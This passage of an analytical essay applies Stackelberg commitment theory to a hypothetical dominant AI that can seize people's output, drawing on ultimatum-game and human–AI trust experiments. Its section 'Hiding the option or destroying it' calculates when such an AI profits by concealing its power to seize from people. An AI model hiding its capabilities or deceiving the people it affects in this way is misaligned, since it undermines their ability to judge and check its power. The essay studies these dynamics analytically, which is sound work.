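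A binding commitment by a dominant AI would also be unprecedented. Strikes, tax revolts and military occupations offer some clues, but there are relatively few of them, they differ in many ways, and each shows only one of the responses people might have made. Even an AI that was extremely good at finding patterns in this record could be unsure whether people would accept p = 0.6, because nobody has observed how people respond to such a commitment.

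The AI could learn how people respond by experimenting. It could begin with complete restraint and lower the probability of restraint by 0.01 each round until people stopped producing. It would earn at least 3 units in every round until then, lose about 2 in the round when they stopped, and afterwards know their threshold to within 0.01. The AI would lose little by learning this way, as long as people forgave the bad round and took each new commitment at face value. But people who realised what the AI was doing could stop producing as soon as the probability fell to 0.99.

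### Acting as if

People could withhold their work whenever the AI's restraint is less than complete, which could lead it to predict that they would never accept less. The AI would then commit to complete restraint and get 3, and people would get 2, twice what the half-and-half commitment gives them. They would be acting as if withholding work from a restrained AI were worth 2 to them, as much as working, when it is really worth 1.

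The outcome is the same as when people announce that they will produce only under complete restraint, but here they announce nothing. The AI faces a preference that it has to accommodate rather than a threat that it might try to break.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, describe how far such pretence can go. They build on a 2021 result by Birmpas and others. If the leader always makes her best commitment against the preferences the follower appears to have, he can bring about any outcome that gives her at least

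max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where x is her commitment, y is his reply and u is her payoff. This is what she can secure even if he does everything he can to hurt her. In the running example it is 2, from certain seizure. Production under complete restraint gives the AI 3, so people can bring it about, and no other outcome is better for them. In other games, the follower's best pretence leaves the leader with no more than this minimum, and she loses the whole advantage of leading.

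Chen and colleagues show that a follower can do this without knowing the leader's payoffs in advance, because he can learn what he needs by experiment. He behaves as if he had certain payoffs, sees what the leader commits to, and tries again with different ones. If he chooses his experiments well, he can find the best pretence in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the game. Designing the leader's best defence against such followers is computationally intractable in general.

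The experiments work because the leader believes that she is meeting a different follower each time. That is realistic for an online shop whose customers can open new accounts at will, but less so for an AI facing humanity, which can't pose as a new follower. Chen and colleagues say that a leader will often find the pretence almost impossible to detect, because the follower always behaves consistently with his invented preferences. But a dominant AI would also know what people had worked for in the past, and might be suspicious if they suddenly seemed to prefer idleness.

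People also lose something by pretending. If the AI tests them by committing to restraint with probability 0.9, they have to withhold and get 1 instead of the 1.8 they would get by producing. A single follower might think the loss worthwhile. Among millions of people, each would be tempted to produce quietly and leave the pretending to everyone else, and the AI would learn from those who did how people really respond.

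It also matters whether people know the AI's goals. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a leader who learns by trial and error which of her actions gives her the highest payoff. Unlike the AI in the running example, she doesn't randomise, and the follower sees her action before he replies. The game below lists her payoff first.

| | Follower's first reply | Follower's second reply |
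|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Leader's second action** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best response to either action is his first reply. If he always gives it, she learns that her first action pays 0.3 and her second 0.2, so she settles on the first and he gets 0.1. If he instead gives his second reply whenever she takes her first action, that action seems to pay her only 0.1, so she settles on the second and he gets 1. She adapts to his behaviour without taking his reasons into account, as did the simple learning algorithms that people exploited in the laboratory.

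A follower who knows only his own payoffs can't plan this. Yu and Chen conclude that his best choice is to respond straightforwardly. So an AI could protect itself by hiding what it wants, but people would then have even less reason to trust it.

### What an AI could learn from people who resist

If people have reasons to mislead the AI, it may be unable to profit from studying them. In one well-known case, a seller offers one item a day to the same buyer, who is equally likely to value every item at 10 or every item at 6. Asking 6 always makes a sale, while asking 10 makes a sale half the time and brings in 5 on average. The seller might ask 10 on the first day to find out which kind of buyer he faces. But a patient buyer who values the item at 10 will refuse, because buying would lead the seller to charge him 10 every day. No scheme of changing prices brings in more on average than asking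 6 every day.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, find that this case is unusual. They study repeated games in which the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower she faces, and the follower takes full account of how his actions will affect her later ones. When the payoffs are random, the probability that she can gain by learning approaches one as the number of possible types increases. She can gain even if he makes no mistakes, by designing a policy for the whole series of rounds that makes it worthwhile for different types to behave differently, and then using what their behaviour reveals.

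Their result assumes that she can bind herself in advance to how she will use what she learns. Otherwise she faces the ratchet effect. A worker who exceeds this year's target can expect a higher one next year, so he holds back. Similarly, people in the running example who readily produced at p = 0.7 would reveal that the AI could probably seize more often, so they might withhold at 0.7 even though producing would leave them better off that day. The AI's ability to predict people therefore depends partly on its ability to commit, because if it can't credibly promise to limit how it uses what it learns about them, they have a reason to keep it from learning as much.

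This is also the clearest reason to expect people to change their behaviour once they know that an AI is modelling them. The accuracy figures from laboratory studies don't account for it, because the people who chose doors and played matrix games had nothing to gain from hiding their preferences. No later offer depended on what they revealed. In the running example, people could gain up to 1 unit a round by hiding their preferences.

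## Whether people respond to the choice alone or also to the options passed over

An AI could lose from having an option it never uses, even if it has bound itself completely, people can see exactly what it has committed to, and it predicts their response without error. This can happen if people respond differently to the same commitment when they know what else the AI could have done. The proof that extra options can't hurt a leader assumes that people respond only to the commitment itself.

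If the follower also responds to the options the leader passed over, the response rule depends on the menu M as well as the commitment x, so we write it as R(x, M). When the menu grows from X to Y, the follower's reply to the leader's old best commitment, x*, may change from R(x*, X) to R(x*, Y). If the new reply is at least as good for the leader, the longer menu can't hurt her. If it is worse, she may end up with less even after choosing the best commitment on the longer menu.

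People don't need to know what other options this AI had to work out what it will do, so those options can matter to them only for some other reason, such as resentment or gratitude.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if he rejects, neither gets anything. The proposer is a leader, since she can't take back her offer and the responder sees it before he replies. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

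In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), proposers had only two ways to split ten units. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other varied from game to game, and the responder knew what it was. The last column of the table shows the proposer's average earnings from offering 8/2, which is 8 times the share of responders who accepted.

| Alternative (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Proposer's average from 8/2 |
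|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% | 4.4 |
| 2/8 | 26.7% | 5.9 |
| None | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10/0 | 8.9% | 7.3 |

Rejecting the offer cost the responder 2 units in every game, but responders were about five times as likely to reject it when the proposer could have split the money equally as when she could have kept it all.

A proposer who can offer only 8/2 gets 6.6 on average. If she can also offer 5/5, offering 8/2 gets her only 4.4, so she does better to offer 5/5, which gets her at most 5. The extra option leaves her worse off even though she leads and picks her best offer. Adding 2/8 instead, a split she would never want to offer, also lowers her payoff, from 6.6 to 5.9, though that drop is smaller and could be partly chance.

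Falk and colleagues conclude that economists can't in general define an action's value by its consequences alone, without considering what else the person could have done. But nearly one responder in five rejected 8/2 even when the proposer had no choice, presumably because they disliked the inequality. The economists Nicklisch and Wolff read the results as evidence that people care about both unequal outcomes and the intentions behind an offer. Only the concern with intentions threatens the proof. A responder who rejects every 8/2 offer, whatever the alternative, follows an ordinary response rule that a leader can learn and plan around.

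### Generous options and threatening ones

The power to seize is more like the 10/0 split than the 5/5 split, because an AI that commits to complete restraint has passed over something worse for people. In the experiment, passing over the worse option made responders more willing to accept. If people treated the AI the same way, its new power would make them more willing to produce under complete restraint, and the AI could do at least as well as before by committing to it. The best evidence that the options passed over matter therefore suggests that the power to seize would not hurt the AI.

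The half-and-half commitment is different because the AI could have chosen complete restraint instead. People may see it much as responders saw an 8/2 offer when the proposer could have offered an equal split. They might refuse to produce under it even if they would accept the same terms from an AI that couldn't offer better ones.

If people respond this way, an AI has more to lose from gaining a generous option. Suppose it can't seize anything, so it gets 3 from restraint, and then it becomes able to pay people. As in the earlier example, paying brings the AI 2.2 and people 3 if they produce. Now suppose 30 per cent of people withhold because they are annoyed that the AI could pay and doesn't. Restraint then brings it 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.4. This is still more than the 2.2 it would get by paying everyone, so it doesn't pay, but it gets 0.6 less than before it had the option.

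The power to seize could hurt the AI if people objected to the power itself. Someone may be unwilling to live in a house if a stranger has a key, even if she is certain the stranger will never come in. People who feel this way give the AI no credit for choosing not to seize, because they mind that it had the choice.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that when the AI can't seize, 10 per cent of people withhold no matter what it commits to, and that when it can seize, 50 per cent do. These percentages are invented. Everyone else responds as before, producing if the probability of restraint, p, is at least 1/2.

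If the AI can't seize, it gets 3 from the 90 per cent who produce and 1 from the rest, an average of 2.8. If it can, half of the people withhold regardless. As long as p is at least 1/2, the other half produce, and the AI gets

0.5(4 − p) + 0.5(2 − p) = 3 − p.

This peaks at 2.5 when p = 1/2. If p is any lower, nobody produces, and the AI gets at most 2.

| | Best commitment | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
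| AI can't seize, 10% withhold regardless | Restraint | 2.8 |
| AI can seize, still 10% | Half-and-half | 3.3 |
| AI can seize, 50% withhold regardless | Half-and-half | 2.5 |

The middle row shows that the option would raise the AI's payoff by 0.5 if people responded only to the commitment. Because people also respond to the menu, the option lowers the payoff by 0.3. The AI loses even though it has chosen its commitment afresh, knows exactly how many people will withhold, and can't break its word. Keeping to complete restraint would leave it with even less, a payoff of 2, because half of the people would still withhold.

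People lose too. When the AI can't seize, they get 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average, but under the half-and-half commitment they get 1 whether they produce or not.

Suppose a share w of people withhold regardless. An AI that can't seize gets 3 − 2w, while one that can gets 3.5 − 2w by committing to the half-and-half mix. The option to seize therefore hurts the AI if it raises w by more than 0.25, up to the point where nobody's production is worth having. An AI that can commit only to single actions has no gain from mixing to offset the loss, so any rise in w leaves it worse off.

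In the ultimatum experiment, adding the equal split to the proposer's options raised rejections by about 26 percentage points, so options passed over can change responses by this much. But the equal split was a generous option, so the figure is a very poor estimate of how people would react to a power to seize.

### What people are reacting to

In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) varied who or what set the split in an ultimatum game: another player who stood to gain, a third party with no stake in the result, or chance. People were willing to accept the smallest amounts when chance set the split. Although the money on offer was the same, responders had nobody to resent, because a random draw does not pass over other options.

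An AI that makes the half-and-half commitment also leaves its final action to chance. I doubt this would make people forgive it, because the AI chose the odds and gains from the draw. They might be more forgiving if a court or a treaty had set the odds.

People may also care what a choice reveals about the person who made it. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg assumes that people become angry when someone turns out to lack a minimum of concern for others, and shows that this could explain how people behave in ultimatum games. On his theory, menus could matter because a proposer who picks 8/2 over an equal split shows that she would rather have 3 more units than be fair, while the responder learns nothing about her from the same offer if she had no alternative.

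If this is the main reason, people who already know what an AI is like would learn less from the options it passes over. Its options would matter most when it was new. A long record of restraint could make people care less about its power, but no record would satisfy those who object to the power itself.

An AI that knew R(x, M) exactly could at least find the best commitment on whatever menu it had. But a response that depends on both the commitment and the menu is harder to learn than a response to commitments alone, and two leading theories of it don't work well. Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, tested them in twelve small ultimatum games played online by nearly 500 people. One theory measures an offer's kindness by its distance from a fixed standard, but this distance predicted people's behaviour poorly. The other compares the offer with each alternative in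 turn, and it couldn't explain behaviour in the richer games. An AI that can commit to any probability from 0 to 1 has a far richer menu than any proposer had in those games.

### Followers who punish leaders

Followers also punish leaders in laboratory versions of Stackelberg's market. *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared markets where one seller chose its output first with markets where both chose at the same time. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. In theory, the leader should produce 12 units and earn 72, and the follower should produce 6 and earn 36. If they choose at the same time, each should produce 8 and earn 64.

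When the leader tried to exploit her position, followers often produced more than their best response. Given how they responded, leaders would have earned more by producing well under 12. Total output was still higher than in the simultaneous markets, whether players changed partners or kept the same one, although competition was less intense when they kept the same one.

A follower in this market can wipe out the leader's advantage at little loss to himself, so a mild grudge is enough to make him do it. If she produces 12 and he produces 7 instead of 6, the price drops by 1. His earnings fall from 36 to 35, while hers fall from 72 to 60, which is less than the 64 she would have got by not leading.

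Under the half-and-half commitment, people could punish the AI at no cost at all.

This experiment doesn't show that followers respond to the options available to the leader, because every leader had the same ones. A follower may have punished the leader for leaving him a small profit or for passing over a fairer quantity, and both motives produce the same result. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary the quantities the leader could choose, as Falk and colleagues did with offers. In *Competing for market shares*, Hörtnagl and colleagues (2019) still described experiments on commitment in markets as scarce.

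### When the leader is a machine

People may not resent a machine's choices the way they resent a person's. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that people often behave more selfishly and less emotionally towards algorithms than towards other people. If people saw an AI as something like a dice roll, they might respond only to what it had committed to. A dominant AI would then be closer to the ideal leader than a human ruler could be.

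Dvorak and colleagues tested how people treat a language model in five games, with 2,905 participants recruited online. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a real person, who kept the winnings. Most participants made separate decisions for a human partner and for ChatGPT.

In three of the games, people had to act without knowing what their partner would do, and in all three they were warier of ChatGPT than of a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time when ChatGPT decided for the other side and 56 per cent when a person did. In the stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if both sides choose it, they cooperated 70 per cent of the time with ChatGPT and 76 per cent with a person. When both sides had to name the same planet out of five, 60 per cent picked the most popular answer with ChatGPT and 69 per cent with a person.

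The trust game is closer to the running example. One player can send 2 units to another, who receives three times as much and decides how much to return. People sent the money 74 per cent of the time when a person made that decision and 62 per cent of the time when ChatGPT did. Their greater caution with ChatGPT was reasonable, because it returned little.

In all these cases, people were responding to what they expected the machine to do. A leader removes that uncertainty by showing them her commitment. The two decisions in which people replied to a choice already made are therefore a better comparison, and in those the machine's involvement made less difference.

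| Response to a known choice | A person chose | ChatGPT chose |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |

People demanded slightly more from the machine than from a person, whereas in Blount's study they had demanded less from a random draw. This is probably because ChatGPT's offer favoured someone who would keep the money. A dominant AI that took things for its own purposes would be closer to that case than to a dice roll, so I expect people would hold its choices against it.

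One comparison in the experiment involves an option that someone passed over. In some games, the person ChatGPT represented had chosen to let it decide when she could have decided herself. In others, a random draw gave ChatGPT the decision. On an index of generosity and cooperation from 0 to 1, people scored 0.53 when she had chosen to delegate and 0.55 when she hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. So people didn't noticeably hold the choice against her, perhaps because most of them thought delegating was acceptable. The experiment didn't vary the offers ChatGPT could have made, so it doesn't test whether people respond to the options a machine passes over.

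How the machine behaves also matters. Researchers call people's lower willingness to cooperate with machines the "machine penalty". *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) reports that language models could overcome it by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. A later version, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), describes the setting as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players could talk beforehand. The altruistic models' failure suggests that an AI's complete restraint may not win people over by itself, although a prisoner's dilemma rewards exploiting a generous partner and the running example does not.

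All these people dealt with chatbots over small sums. Dvorak and colleagues used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT and gave participants no chance to learn by dealing with it repeatedly. None of their participants depended on it for a living or had reason to fear it.

### Higher stakes

Someone who gives up the price of a coffee to punish a greedy stranger might not give up a year's harvest. To see how much this helps the AI, let r be what people would sacrifice to avoid working for an AI that could seize from them. They produce only if 2p − r is at least 1, so the AI needs

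p ≥ (1 + r)/2.

If r is at most 1, the AI can find such a p and gets 3.5 − r/2. When r is 0.4, for example, it commits to restraint with probability 0.7 and gets 3.3. That is more than the 3 it got without the power to seize, so the AI still gains after compensating people for a moderate grievance. If r is above 1, people withhold even under complete restraint, and the AI gets 2.

In the hypothetical case, the half of the population who withheld regardless must have had an r above 1. If all the payoffs grew a thousandfold and people's resentment grew more slowly, r would shrink relative to what they could earn, and some of them would go back to work. The AI would stop losing from the option once its new power drove away no more than a quarter of the population.

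But resentment may not grow more slowly. Someone who would only be irritated by another's power to take a few coins from her could find her life dominated by the power to take everything she owns. People have also accepted heavy losses in strikes and boycotts, especially when others were doing the same.

### Hiding the option or destroying it

People can respond only to the options they think the AI has, so it could conceal its power to seize. In the hypothetical case, concealment would let it commit to complete restraint and get 2.8. It would have to give up the half-and-half commitment, because making that commitment would reveal the power.

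If people find out before they choose, half of them withhold and the AI gets 2. If the probability of discovery is d, hiding gives the AI 2.8 − 0.8d on average, which is more than the 2.5 from acting openly when d is below 3/8. This assumes that people don't also punish the deception.

Suspicion alone may not provoke people. When Dvorak and colleagues' participants couldn't tell whether they were facing ChatGPT or a person, they behaved as they did towards people, although they expected others to be using ChatGPT secretly. But a dominant AI would attract suspicion more readily. If people assume that any AI of its kind can seize, an AI that can't will suffer the same loss as one that can, unless it proves that it lacks the power.

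The AI could also destroy the option in public. If people respond only to the options that remain, this would raise its payoff from 2.5 back to 2.8, so it would be worth giving up as much as 0.3 to do so. An AI that could always do this without giving anything up would be safe from new options, because it could return to its old menu whenever the new one left it worse off.

Even so, an extra option can hurt a leader. The commuter would not pay to close the bus route, since she can ignore it, but if an agent would pay to lose an option, that option has negative value to it.

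Unlike Schelling's army, the AI would be destroying a power only because people object to its having one. They may still object afterwards, because the AI would probably know how to rebuild its means of seizing things, whereas an army that burns a bridge can't cross the river.
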